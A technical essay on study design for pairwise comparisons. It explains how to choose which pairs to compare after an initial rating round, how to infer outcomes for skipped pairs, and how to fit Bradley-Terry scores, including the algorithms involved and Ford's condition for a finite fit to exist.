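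Both rules can produce too many comparisons when ratings cluster on a few levels, so a study also needs a cap. Mahmoudpour and colleagues allowed each viewer at most 200 comparisons, to keep the session to 20–25 minutes. They also compared only pairs within the two middle levels of their four-level scale, leaving out "same" and "much worse". The cap still allowed 82% of the eligible pairs on average. The 20 viewers at the first laboratory each made about 177 of the 1,236 possible comparisons between versions of the same scene.

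When the cap forces a researcher to drop pairs, it is best to drop them at random while keeping the number of comparisons per item roughly equal. Cutting off the end of an ordered list could leave some items with no comparisons.

Another approach is to make extra comparisons involving the top-rated items. In *Resorting Media Ratings*, the writer Gwern argues that readers of film or book ratings want to find the best works and don't care about fine distinctions among mediocre ones. For a personal list of about 458 anime, Gwern would give the lowest of ten ratings to the bottom half and the highest to only two titles. The same reasoning applies to a study that has to pick one winner, such as the most pleasant touch. It applies less well to a study of how pleasantness depends on speed, which requires accurate scores for unpleasant touches too. A good item whose pre-rating was too low would also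 miss the extra comparisons, so the top group should extend at least one level below the apparent contenders.

### Expected information gain

Rules based on ratings fix the pairs in advance. Adaptive methods refit the scores as answers arrive and then choose the next pair. They also account for how uncertain each score is, which p(1 − p) alone does not measure.

Li, Mantiuk and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid-MST*, describe the current estimate of a score difference as a normal distribution. The expected information gain of a pair is the average amount by which an answer would change that distribution. It can be written as

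gain = H(average p) − average H(p),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and both averages run over the plausible score differences. The first term is the unpredictability of the answer now. The second is the part that would remain even if someone knew the true difference, because people are inconsistent.

When the standard error s of the difference is fairly small, the gain is about ½ × s² × p(1 − p). If two items seem equal, with a standard error of 0.5, the gain is about 0.03. If two items seem to be 2 points apart, with a standard error of 1, the gain is about 0.05. The more distant pair is the better choice because its difference is less certain.

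Choosing the pair with the highest gain every time has two drawbacks. Only one person can work at a time, since each choice depends on the previous answer, and the method may keep returning to the same few items. Li and colleagues' Hybrid-MST addresses both by switching methods partway:

1. Record one win in each direction for every pair, so that the first fit has finite scores.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model and calculate the expected gain of every pair.
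3. Until there have been n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, ask about the pair with the highest gain, then refit.
4. After that, select n − 1 pairs at once with a minimum spanning tree, collect all the answers, and refit.

A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all items without forming a loop. The minimum spanning tree is the one with the lowest total weight, where each link's weight is 1 divided by its expected gain. For 15 items, it has 14 pairs and includes every item at least once. In Li and colleagues' simulations, choosing single pairs worked better up to one full set of comparisons, and the tree worked better beyond that, especially when people made many mistakes. The tree also saves time. With 100 items, 99 people could judge a batch in about 18 seconds, whereas choosing and judging the pairs one by one would take half an hour.

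For 60 simulated items, Hybrid-MST needed 75–77% fewer comparisons than a design in which 15 people each compared all 1,770 pairs, but that still leaves more than 6,000 comparisons. Participants in the ultrasound experiment made about 54 each. With that few, Hybrid-MST would never reach the 105 comparisons at which it switches to the tree.

*Hybrid-MST* calculates the gain from the two compared items alone. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020) introduced ASAP in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*. ASAP also considers how an answer would change the scores of all the other items. In a simulation with 200 items, ASAP reached a set accuracy after 7,065 comparisons and Hybrid-MST after 10,550. At 5 seconds per comparison, this is 9.8 hours against 14.6. When Mikhailiuk and colleagues removed the spanning tree from ASAP, it compared some items much more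 often than others and became less accurate.

Simpler methods may do nearly as well. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025) tested one that gives each item an Elo score, the running score used in chess, and builds a spanning tree from the pairs with the closest scores. In simulations with up to 32 items, it ranked items more accurately than Hybrid-MST and usually estimated their scores about as well. It did better than Hybrid-MST when judgments were very noisy, probably because the noise made Hybrid-MST's predictions of information gain less accurate.

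Mikhailiuk and colleagues found that sorting methods produced less accurate scores than information-gain methods, though not clearly worse rankings. But the sorting methods they tested did not use a spanning tree. Keeping the comparisons balanced may therefore matter as much as calculating the gain precisely. Webb and Picinali did not test ASAP, and both studies' simulations assume that all judges share one set of true scores.

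*Adaptive comparison matrix* (Motoyoshi, 2020) uses an even simpler rule, which favors pairs with a low value of |2p − 1| + m/n, where m is the number of responses an item already has and n is the number of items. The first term is lowest for evenly matched pairs, and the second is lowest for items with few responses. In Motoyoshi's simulations, choosing items at random took about five times as many trials as this rule did, although each trial showed eight items instead of two.

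These methods usually start with no knowledge of the items. *Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts from ratings instead. For each rater, the method counts a win for the higher-rated item in each pair, or half a win for each item if they tie. It adds up these results over all raters, then uses a version of Hybrid-MST to choose which pairs to compare directly. However far apart two items' ratings are, the method can still select that pair if the estimated difference is uncertain enough. But it gives a win inferred from ratings the same weight as a win in a direct comparison. If the ratings share a bias, the scores will look more certain than they are, and the method will avoid the pairs that could reveal the bias.

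### R2R and Resorter

Two working systems show that a rate-then-compare procedure can be simple. R2R (Rating to Ranking) is a web application in which students assess each other's presentations. According to Dery's *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, students had graded so generously that nearly every project received a median grade of "outstanding" or "very good", the top two of five levels.

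In R2R, a student grades each project right after its presentation. If the student has already given other projects the same grade, the application asks whether the new project is better than the lowest-ranked of them. It then moves up the ranking within that grade until the new project loses a comparison or reaches the top. Suppose a student has rated projects A and B "outstanding" and prefers A. When the student also rates project C "outstanding", the application first compares C with B. If C loses, it goes below B after one question. If C wins, the application compares it with A.

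Dery analyzed the answers of 244 students in ten sessions with 8 to 12 projects each. Students made an average of 6.5 to 14.6 comparisons each, depending on the session, which is 62–77% fewer than comparing all pairs would have required. They made fewer because they compared only projects with the same grade and were not asked about pairs whose order followed from earlier answers.

The second saving is risky. If a student ranks C below B by mistake, the student never compares C with A, so no later answer can reveal the error. Dery notes that the procedure prevents cycles, in which a student prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It does this by skipping the comparison that could complete a cycle, so the absence of cycles doesn't show that students are consistent. Skipping these comparisons is acceptable for R2R, which orders projects by median grade and uses the students' rankings only to break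 ties by vote. The resulting data are a poor basis for Bradley-Terry scores, because the model estimates the distances between projects from how often people disagree with the general order.

Resorter, Gwern's command-line program, uses the Bradley-Terry model and allows for inconsistent answers. The user supplies a list of n items, with or without ratings. The program compares each item's rating with that of the next item in the list and records a win, a loss or a tie, giving only n − 1 starting outcomes. It then fits the model, picks an item, and pairs it with whichever of its two neighbors in the current ranking has the larger standard error. It refits the model after each answer. Unless the user sets another limit, the program asks approximately n × ln n questions, or roughly 460 for 100 items.

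Gwern's program at first always asked about the items with the largest standard errors, but it kept returning to the same ones. Gwern doesn't know why. One possible cause is that the software measures every standard error relative to a reference item, whose own standard error is zero, so items far from the reference keep looking uncertain. The published code avoids this by starting from the most uncertain item only in every third question and from a random item in the others.

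Gwern considered expected information gain, but estimated that a simple implementation would take 31 minutes to choose each question for 20 items. Li and colleagues' faster approximation took about 0.15 seconds per question for 20 items on an ordinary laptop. Gwern's other argument still holds for small projects, since answering five unnecessary questions about films takes a user only a few seconds.

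### The cost of a comparison

The best number of comparisons also depends on how long each one takes. In *Why rate when you could compare?* (Clark, Howard and colleagues, 2018), 56 students judged the physical strength of 82 men from photographs. Each student rated every photograph from 1 to 7 and compared 82 random pairs. On average, a rating took 996 milliseconds and a comparison took 636. Comparisons therefore took about one-third less time, not "2/3 quicker" as the abstract states.

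Even that overstates the time saved over a whole session, because the students looked at the photographs for two seconds before they could respond. With those two seconds included, a comparison took 2.6 seconds and a rating 3.0, a saving of only 12%.

Clark and colleagues also found that comparisons from half the students predicted the men's grip strength about as well as ratings from all of them (correlations of 0.41 and 0.40). They suggest that a study using comparisons may need only half as many participants. However, the comparison task showed each photograph twice and the rating task only once. The extra viewing added no time here because people can take in two photographs side by side. It would add a lot of time with long texts, videos or touches, which people have to read, watch or feel one after the other.

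A rough calculation can help decide whether comparisons are worth the effort. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between two items' ratings, in Bradley-Terry points, and let I be the average information per comparison. Rating all n items once estimates each score difference with variance σ². Spreading M comparisons evenly over all pairs estimates it with variance of about (n − 1)/(M × I). The two variances are equal when M is about (n − 1)/(I × σ²), so one comparison adds about as much precision as I × σ² ratings.

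Suppose one rating level equals 2 Bradley-Terry points. The noise that Pombo and colleagues found, 0.91 levels, is then about 1.8 points. Because of this noise, many tied items are not really equal, and the average information from comparing them is about 0.17, instead of the 0.25 it would be if they were. A comparison therefore gives a little over half as much information as a rating. This fraction falls to less than a fifth if a level equals 1 point, and rises to nearly one if a level equals 3 points.

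In the painting study by Bethi and colleagues, a comparison took 0.39 times as long as a rating, so at 2 points per level, comparisons would add more precision than a second round of ratings in the same time. For the computer-generated gestures in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, the ratio was 0.81, and a second round of ratings would add more precision overall. But this calculation overstates the benefit of repeated ratings, because it assumes that their errors are independent. A person who avoids the ends of the scale will do so again in the second round. The calculation also treats all pairs as equally important, while in most studies researchers add comparisons because they care about the close pairs.

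The next table shows what can be done with 15 items in the time needed for 60 ratings, 15 of which are used in the first round.

| Material | Time for a comparison, relative to a rating | Comparisons in the remaining time | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.39 | 115 | Compare all 105 pairs |
| Gestures | 0.81 | 55 | Compare ties twice and neighboring levels once |
| Photographs of men | 0.88 | 51 | Compare ties twice and most neighboring pairs once |
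| Long texts, both read afresh | about 2 | 22 | Rate again, then make 15 comparisons, mostly of ties |

There is no reason to skip any pairs when comparisons are quick and there are few items. If comparisons are slow, a second round of ratings takes only as long as seven or eight of them and makes both the choice of pairs and the outcomes filled in for skipped pairs more reliable. Selective comparison is most useful between these extremes, or when there are too many items to compare every pair even if each comparison is quick.

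### Practical choices

People who can't tell two items apart may pick the one on the left or the one they saw first out of habit. Selective comparison concentrates on pairs that are hard to tell apart, so the researcher should randomize the positions. When a person compares a pair twice, the positions should be swapped the second time. Someone who always picks the left item will then produce one win for each item, which correctly shows no preference.

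The two comparisons should also be well apart, because a person who has just judged a pair may repeat the answer from memory. One way to separate them is to divide the session into two blocks and put one comparison of each tied pair in each block. Clark and colleagues also used two blocks, showing every photograph once in each, to keep the number of comparisons per photograph equal and spread them over the task.

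Studies differ on whether people may declare a tie. R2R doesn't allow ties, and Dery acknowledges that forcing a choice may distort the preferences of students who are indifferent. Resorter accepts ties and gives each item half a win. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares computer-generated speech in Indian languages, lets people answer "both good" or "both bad" instead of choosing one of the two samples. Those options preserve some information about absolute quality that an ordinary comparison loses.

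After a rating stage, it is usually better to forbid ties in the pairwise comparisons. Raters could already call two items equal by giving them the same rating, and the second stage is meant to detect slight preferences. If many raters share a slight preference, forced choices will show it as a split such as 60 to 40, while a tie option would let them avoid choosing. Ties make more sense when some items may be indistinguishable, such as two lightly compressed versions of one image.

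The researcher should also compare some pairs that the rule would skip. A few far-apart pairs can be drawn at random for each participant and mixed in with the rest. Picking only suspicious pairs would make the ratings look worse than they are. In the ultrasound experiment, five random pairs for each of ten people would add about 9% to the number of comparisons. If none of those 50 answers contradicted the ratings, the true rate of contradictions among far-apart pairs would probably be below 6%, treating the answers as independent. Five pairs are too few to judge any one participant's ratings. A contradiction could also come from a careless answer, so the researcher should repeat the pair later in the session before concluding that the ratings were wrong.

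## Filling in the pairs that nobody compared

After the direct comparisons, many pairs still have no outcome. In the ultrasound experiment, participants skipped an average of 64 of the 105 pairs. The researcher can leave these pairs blank or infer their outcomes from the pre-ratings.

Market researchers have long inferred some answers so that they can ask fewer questions. An article from Quirk's, *Data use evaluating paired comparisons maximum difference and traditional ranking*, describes a survey of five items that asks about only five of the ten pairs: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, 4 with 5, and 1 with 5. If someone prefers 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, the researcher infers that they prefer 1 to 3. But if they prefer both 1 and 3 to 2, the researcher can't infer which of 1 and 3 they prefer. Ratings leave fewer such gaps because they order any two items that received different ratings.

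### Conversion rules

The conversion works on one person's ratings at a time:

1. If the ratings of two items differ, record one win for the higher-rated item.
2. If the ratings are equal, record half a win for each item.
3. If the person has also compared the pair directly, either replace the converted outcome with the direct one or add the two together.

Satake and colleagues convert only the skipped pairs, none of which are ties, so they don't need the second rule. Mahmoudpour and colleagues convert every pair, then replace a tie's two half-wins with the direct outcome if the viewer compared that pair. Ties that the viewer never compared, such as two images both rated "much worse", keep their half-wins. Ling and colleagues also convert every pair, but they add the direct outcomes to the converted ones.

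| Pair | Wins if direct outcomes replace | Wins if direct outcomes are added |
|---|---|---|
| A and B tied, A wins one comparison | A 1, B 0 | A 1.5, B 0.5 |
| A rated one level higher, B wins one comparison | A 0, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |
| A rated two levels higher, no comparison | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 |

The second row shows the main difference. If the outcomes are added, one upset only cancels the rating, and the person has to choose B twice before B leads. This protects against careless answers but weakens the stage meant to correct the ratings. Replacement lets a single answer overturn the rating and discards whatever the rating showed about that pair. For ties, replacement is the better choice because the half-wins contained no information about the order.

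Code for the conversion should also count each pair only once. Ling and colleagues' published procedure runs through all pairs in both orders, so code that follows it literally would record every converted win twice, giving a rating twice the weight of a direct comparison.

Half-wins are a rough way to handle ties. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyzes a survey of 303 students who compared six universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. A model that splits the "no preference" answers evenly gives London a 66% chance of beating Paris. A model that treats "no preference" as a separate answer gives 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. Both models rank the six universities in the same order, but Cattelan warns that the results can differ when many people express no preference.

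Giving each item in a tied pair half a win affects the fit as strongly as one full comparison. It pulls their scores together, as if someone had compared the items and found them equal. On a four-level scale, many items with the same rating are not equal, so it may be better to leave uncompared ties blank if other outcomes already connect the items.

### The conversion by Dittrich and colleagues

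Dittrich and colleagues also turn ratings into comparisons, but they treat all of a person's outcomes as a single observation, called a pattern. *Paired Comparison Preference Models* (Dittrich and Hatzinger, 2011) explains the procedure with a 1996 British survey in which people rated their concern about the ozone layer, unemployment and declining moral standards from 1 (a great deal) to 4 (not at all).

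Suppose someone answers 1, 4 and 4. For each pair, the researcher writes 1 if the first item causes more concern, −1 if the second does, and 0 for a tie. The ozone layer beats both of the others, which tie, so the pattern is (1, 1, 0). Its probability is

P(1, 1, 0) = Δ × √(π₁/π₂) × √(π₁/π₃) × γ₂₃.

Each win contributes the square root of the ratio of the two strengths, and a loss would contribute the reciprocal. A win is therefore π₁/π₂ times as likely as a loss, other things being equal, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The factor γ₂₃ allows ties to be more or less common than the strengths alone would imply. In the British data, adding one such factor for all pairs lowered the deviance, a measure of misfit, by 3,350, when a drop of about 4 would have been statistically significant.

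The constant Δ makes the probabilities of all possible patterns add up to 1. Three pairs with three outcomes each could form 27 patterns, but ratings can't produce most of them. For example, no set of ratings can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If people rate three items on a two-level scale, only seven patterns can occur.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ignores this restriction because it treats each converted pair as a separate judgment. Hatzinger and Dittrich (2011), in *prefmod*, warn that this gives biased estimates when the comparisons come from rankings. For example, suppose three items have scores of 1, 0 and −1. If people judged the three pairs independently, about 13% of the sets of three judgments would be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). Rankings cannot be circular, so the pattern model spreads all the probability over the six possible orders. An ordinary fit to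 pairs taken from those rankings gives scores of about 1.25, 0 and −1.25, so the gaps between items are 25% too wide.

The pattern model can also include terms for the dependence between comparisons that share an item. Dittrich and Hatzinger tried this on data from 239 students in Vienna, who compared four qualities of a good teacher. Four of the 12 dependence terms were statistically significant, but leaving out the dependence would have changed no quality's estimate by more than 0.03. The students made every comparison themselves, however, and the dependence is much stronger when a researcher derives many outcomes from one rating.

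Francis's version keeps the size of the rating gap. A lead of h steps contributes (πₐ/π_b)ʰ, so a gap of three counts three times as much on the logarithmic scale as a gap of one. This makes better use of the ratings than recording only a win, provided the steps are equal in size.

Software such as Hatzinger and Maier's R package *prefmod* (2025) can fit these models, but the number of patterns grows very quickly with the number of items. Fifteen items on a seven-level scale can produce more than two trillion patterns, so a full pattern model is practical only for a handful of items. Researchers with longer lists usually treat the converted outcomes as if they were independent.

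### Reasons to fill in

Filling in the missing pairs connects items that no one compared. If a person's ratings form two groups with an empty level between them, comparisons of items with tied or adjacent ratings cannot show which group is better, although the ratings make that clear. When people compare only tied items, as in the study by Mahmoudpour and colleagues, no comparison links one level of a person's scale to another.

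Even if every rating level is used, errors add up along the chain of direct comparisons between the best and worst items. Filling in outcomes for pairs of distant items keeps the overall order stable.

Ling and colleagues measured how much ratings help at the start of a study. On one of their datasets, the first scores had a rank correlation of about 0.91 with the final reference when the method began with converted ratings, and between 0.2 and 0.4 when it began without ratings. This result somewhat favors the ratings because the reference came from the same observers' full results. These figures also come from the first one or two rounds of comparisons, when a method without ratings has almost no data.

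Mahmoudpour and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.984 between their combined scores and scores from ratings alone. Like the high correlations in the ultrasound experiment, this shows only that filling in the missing pairs preserves the order of the ratings.

### How often an obvious outcome is wrong

Satake and colleagues filled in skipped pairs because they considered the outcomes obvious. Their example is one touch rated +2 and another rated −3, where few people would dispute the outcome. But their rule also fills in pairs whose ratings differ by two points, and those outcomes are much less certain.

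The risk depends on how noisy the ratings are. The table is based on a model in which each rating equals the item's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error, with no rounding. The middle row uses the noise that Pombo and colleagues measured in repeated beauty ratings, which was 0.91 points for the difference between two ratings, or about 0.64 points per rating.

| Standard deviation of the error in one rating | Two equal items rated 2 or more apart | Two equal items rated 3 or more apart | Wrong order at a gap of 2 | Wrong order at a gap of 3 |
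|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.64 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 3% | 8% | 1.7% |

The last two columns matter most to the researcher, who sees the gap but not the true values. Both are calculated as if all true differences were equally likely beforehand. Real items are usually closer together than that implies, so the actual error rates are somewhat higher.

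If a person spreads 15 items evenly over seven levels, the rule of Satake and colleagues fills in 68 pairs, 24 of them with a gap of exactly two. With an error of one point per rating, about two of the 68 would be in the wrong order, nearly all at a gap of two. With the noise from the beauty ratings, there would be one wrong pair for every three people. The assumption is therefore reasonable only when raters are careful, so a threshold that is safe in one study can be unsafe in another.

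In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested converted ratings against direct comparisons. People rated a language model's responses from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, compared them in pairs. The two methods disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons.

That figure is weak evidence against filling in comparisons where the ratings are far apart. Bansal and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever one method gave a tie and the other a winner. About 80% of the responses received ratings above 4, which leaves room for many ties but few large gaps. People also saw the pairs with inconsistent outcomes as closer together. Direct comparisons were unreliable too. Agreement between one person and the majority of three others was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

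Using one person's ratings to predict someone else's choices is even riskier. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's rating of a response differed by an average of 1.08 points from the rounded average of three other people's ratings. If these differences are roughly normal, each rating has an error of about 1.2 points, which is worse than the bottom row of the table. Part of that error comes from differences in taste or strictness.

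*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each of two responses from 1 to 5. The paper converts each person's ratings into a preference, treating a gap of one as slight and a gap of two or more as significant. Agreement between people on these preferences, measured by a weighted kappa where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.389. It was lower, at 0.268, in MultiPref, where people stated their preferences directly. The conversion is therefore probably not the main source of the disagreement, although the two datasets contain different material.

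None of these studies reports how often a person reverses their own two-point gap when they see the two items together.

### One rating, many records

In the ultrasound experiment, each participant's 15 ratings produced 64 filled-in comparisons. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appeared in an average of 8.6 of them, all of which used its single rating. Filled-in comparisons made up 54% of the outcomes in the final fit.

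The Bradley-Terry model treats these outcomes as independent pieces of evidence. Suppose someone rates three of 15 items 0 and two items at each of the other six levels. One of the three items rated 0 has eight filled-in comparisons, with four wins over the items at −2 and −3 and four losses to those at +2 and +3. If the person mistakenly rates it +2 instead, it has eight wins and no losses. Eight wins in separate comparisons would be strong evidence, since an average item would win all eight only once in 256 attempts, but these wins all come from one mistaken rating.

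The direct comparisons limit the damage. The misrated item is compared with the items at +1, +2 and +3, which are all better, and should lose to most of them. It will probably finish below them, but still above the other two items rated 0, because no one compares it with those. A slip to +3 would be harder to correct, because the item would be given wins over the two items at +1, which are better, instead of being compared with them.

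Direct comparisons by one person aren't fully independent, as Cattelan points out, because the person judges the same items repeatedly. Filling in comparisons from ratings makes this dependence much worse, and standard errors that ignore it are too small. If a study pools many participants, the researcher can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole participants and refitting the scores. For a single participant, the researcher can repeatedly add random errors of a realistic size to the ratings, fill in the skipped pairs again and refit. The spread of the resulting scores shows how sensitive they are to errors in the ratings.

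Filled-in comparisons also make people look more consistent than they are. Cattelan cites a study that checked the reliability of wiring experts by looking for circular judgments of risk in aircraft, such as judging A riskier than B, B riskier than C, and C riskier than A. That check fails on filled-in data because comparisons derived from numerical ratings can't be circular.

Fifteen items form 455 groups of three. If a person compared every pair by tossing a coin, about a quarter of these groups would be circles. With the ratings spread as above and the rule of Satake and colleagues, only 87 groups can be circles, because filled-in comparisons rule out a circle in the other 368. A person who tossed a coin once for each compared pair would then produce circles in only about 5% of all groups. A consistency check should therefore use only groups in which the person compared all three pairs.

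### Stretched scores

Filled-in wins overstate how consistently people would choose one item over the other. Suppose ten people would split 9 to 1 if they compared two items directly. The Bradley-Terry score difference would be ln 9, or 2.20. If all ten rate the same item at least two points higher and the researcher fills in ten wins, the data leave out the one choice that would have gone the other way. The estimated difference from this pair alone is then infinite. Adding half a win to each side, a common fix, gives ln(10.5/0.5), or 3.04, which is still 39% too large.

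The error is larger for distances between dissimilar items, because the filled-in comparisons push their scores apart. Upsets in the direct comparisons between similar items keep those items' scores close together. Satake and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from −3 to +3, which hides the stretching at the ends and squeezes the differences in the middle.

Converting ratings to full wins also discards the size of the gap between them. If someone rates three items +3, +1 and −3, the items get two wins, one win and none. A Bradley-Terry fit with half a win added to each side of every pair puts the items at about 0.76, 0 and −0.76. The middle item ends up halfway between the other two, although the person rated it closer to the best one.

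The results of Mahmoudpour and colleagues may show slight stretching. They estimated scores from 49 of their 50 viewers, used those scores to predict the remaining viewer's direct comparisons, and repeated this for each viewer. The logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice averaged −1.06, which is worse than the −0.69 that would result from giving both images a 50% chance every time.

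Overconfident scores can produce such a result even when their order is mostly right. If the favored image won 60% of the comparisons but the scores gave it a 92% chance each time, the average would be −1.06. Filled-in wins are one likely cause of the overconfidence. Another is that each viewer compared only images they had rated the same, which were probably closer together for that viewer than for the other 49.

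### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is to have people also compare items rated two points apart, so that the researcher fills in only pairs with gaps of three or more. For 15 items spread evenly over seven levels, this raises the number of judgments from 46 to 70. With an error of one point per rating, the expected number of wrong filled-in pairs falls from about 2.3 per person to 0.4. With the smaller error in the beauty ratings, the 24 extra judgments would prevent only a third of a wrong pair per person on average, so the time is better spent elsewhere.

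The researcher can also give each filled-in comparison a weight below one, say 0.4 of a win, to keep 64 inferred outcomes from outweighing 54 real ones. This does not remove the stretching, because 0.4 wins against no losses is still a perfect record. In the example of ten people, a weight of 0.4 gives 4 wins to 0, and adding half a win to each side happens to give the correct difference of 2.20. With 20 people who would split 18 to 2, the correct difference is still 2.20, but the weighted method gives 2.83.

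A better remedy for stretching is to record a probability instead of a win. If people choose the higher-rated item in 90% of direct comparisons at a given rating gap, each filled-in pair at that gap adds 0.9 of a win for the higher-rated item and 0.1 for the other. The estimated difference for the pair is 2.20, regardless of the number of people. Larger gaps can have higher probabilities, which restores some of the information lost by recording full wins. The researcher can also multiply both fractions by a weight to allow for the dependence between records.

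The probability has to come from data. Guessing it is not much better than recording a full win, because small differences near 100% have large effects on the scores. A probability of 0.95 implies a score difference of 2.94, and 0.99 implies 4.60.

This is a second use for the random far-apart pairs that people should compare anyway. A pilot with ten people and five such pairs each gives 50 outcomes. The researcher should decide beforehand what to do with the result, for example:

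- With 0 to 2 upsets, keep the threshold and the full wins.
- With 3 to 5, keep the threshold but replace the wins with probabilities.
- With 6 or more, also have people compare items two points apart, and run the audit again on the remaining gaps.

The next table shows how often each result would occur, treating the 50 outcomes as independent.

| True rate of upsets in skipped pairs | 0–2 upsets | 3–5 upsets | 6 or more upsets |
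|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 50% | 38% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

An audit of this size reliably detects a bad threshold but can't distinguish an upset rate of 2% from one of 5%. A study that needs accurate distances as well as an order should use more pairs, or record probabilities even after a clean audit. To avoid a probability of exactly 1, the researcher can add half an upset to the count and one to the number of pairs. Four upsets in 50 then give 4.5/51, or about 9%, so each filled-in comparison counts as 0.91 of a win for the higher-rated item and 0.09 for the lower-rated one.

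Most errors should occur at the smallest skipped gap, so the researcher should also count upsets separately for each gap. In the evenly spread example, only about 18 of 50 randomly drawn pairs would have a gap of two. Drawing half the pairs from that gap gives a better estimate of its upset rate, but the researcher then has to weight each gap's rate by the number of skipped pairs at that gap to get an overall rate.

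When an audited pair enters the final fit, its direct outcome should replace the filled-in one, whether or not it was an upset. Replacing only the upsets would make distant items look closer than they are. The direct outcomes also link the top and bottom of the scale with real choices, so a study with enough of them can leave the other skipped pairs blank. Fitting a model that uses the ratings directly also avoids filled-in wins.

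## Fitting one set of scores to ratings and comparisons

Once every pair has an outcome or a deliberate blank, the researcher looks for the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the whole record. This is routine with ordinary comparison data but often fails with selective comparison, because all the filled-in wins favor the higher-rated items and there may be no finite set of scores that fits best.

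### The weighted likelihood

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times item i beats item j. A direct win adds 1 and a filled-in win adds λ, a weight between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. The log-likelihood of a set of scores is

L(θ) = Σ wᵢⱼ × log P(i beats j),

where the sum includes each pair in both orders. Satake and colleagues' method corresponds to λ = 1, and λ = 0 leaves the skipped pairs blank.

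Let Wᵢ be item i's total number of weighted wins, and let nᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ be the total weight of the records for one pair. Setting the derivative for each score to zero gives

Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × P(i beats j).

At the best fit, each item's expected wins equal its recorded wins, as Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. This is an easy way to check fitting software. If an item has 9 wins but its fitted win probabilities add up to 7.5 across its comparisons, the program either stopped too early or added a penalty.

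### Finding the maximum

The equation has no direct solution, because every strength depends on the others. The minorize-maximize algorithm starts with equal strengths and repeatedly applies

new πᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)].

The log-likelihood is hard to maximize directly because each term −log(πᵢ + πⱼ) involves two strengths. Replacing each of these terms with its tangent at the current strengths gives a simpler function that can be maximized over each strength separately, which leads to the formula above. The simpler function equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths and is never above it, so a step that raises the simpler function also raises the log-likelihood. Hunter (2004), in *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley–Terry models*, gives conditions under which such algorithms converge to the unique best fit. The method is much older for the basic model. *Efficient computation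 of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out that it is identical to Zermelo's algorithm.

Suppose A wins three of four comparisons with B, and B wins three of four with C. In the best fit, A is three times as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C. If all three items start with equal strengths, the ratio of A's strength to B's is 1.5 after one round, 2 after two, 2.36 after three and 2.98 after ten. Butler and Whelan describe the procedure as slow but reliable and easy to program. The slowness hardly matters for 15 items.

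The Python library choix offers a faster method called iterative Luce spectral ranking. It uses a random walk that moves from each item to one that beat it. The rate of moving from j to i is wᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). If the strengths in these rates are correct, the share of time the walk spends at each item is proportional to its strength. The algorithm starts with equal strengths, calculates the shares, uses them as the new strengths and repeats until they stop changing. In the example above, the first pass gives the exact answer because the comparisons form a chain without loops.

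According to *Types of Data* in the choix documentation, each comparison is a pair of numbers with the winner first. A list of these pairs gives each one the same weight. To use a λ below 1, the researcher can use the dense-data functions in choix's *API Reference*, which accept a table of wins that may contain fractions.

### Ford's condition

These algorithms can't always find a finite solution, because one may not exist. Ford proved in 1957 that one exists if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a network with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. It must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

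The simplest violation is an item that always wins or always loses. The Detroit Lions lost every game of the 2008 National Football League season, so no finite score fits their record best, because a lower score always makes those losses more probable. Yan (2014) uses this season as an example in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*.

Selective comparison makes violations much more likely. In one person's data, a line between two neighboring levels separates the higher-rated items from the lower-rated ones. Every filled-in record across that line is a win for the upper group, so the lower group can win only through an upset in a direct comparison. Avoiding a violation therefore requires at least one upset across every boundary between occupied levels. If people directly compare only items rated up to one point apart, that upset must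 be between items from the two levels next to the boundary.

If a person uses +1 and −1 but not 0, no answer they give can produce a finite solution. Any two items on opposite sides of the empty level are at least two points apart, so the researcher fills in the outcome of every comparison between them. If people also compare items two points apart, this happens only when two levels in a row are empty.

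*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that Ford's condition is informative only after all the outcomes are known. In selective comparison, however, an empty rating level shows right after the rating stage that the condition will fail. Adding comparisons across the gap helps only if a lower-rated item wins at least one of them.

Even without empty levels, most individual fits probably fail. Suppose a person spreads 15 items over seven levels, with three items on one of the middle levels and two on each of the others. Four boundaries between levels then have four direct comparisons each, and the other two have six. If levels are 1 Bradley-Terry point apart, 27% of these comparisons are upsets, and the chance of an upset at all six boundaries is about 19%. At 2 points per level, about 12% are upsets and the chance is below 1%. Even with an upset at every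 boundary, the fit fails if an item is undefeated. This happens if the person twice prefers one of the two top-rated items to the other, and the preferred item also beats everything on the level below.

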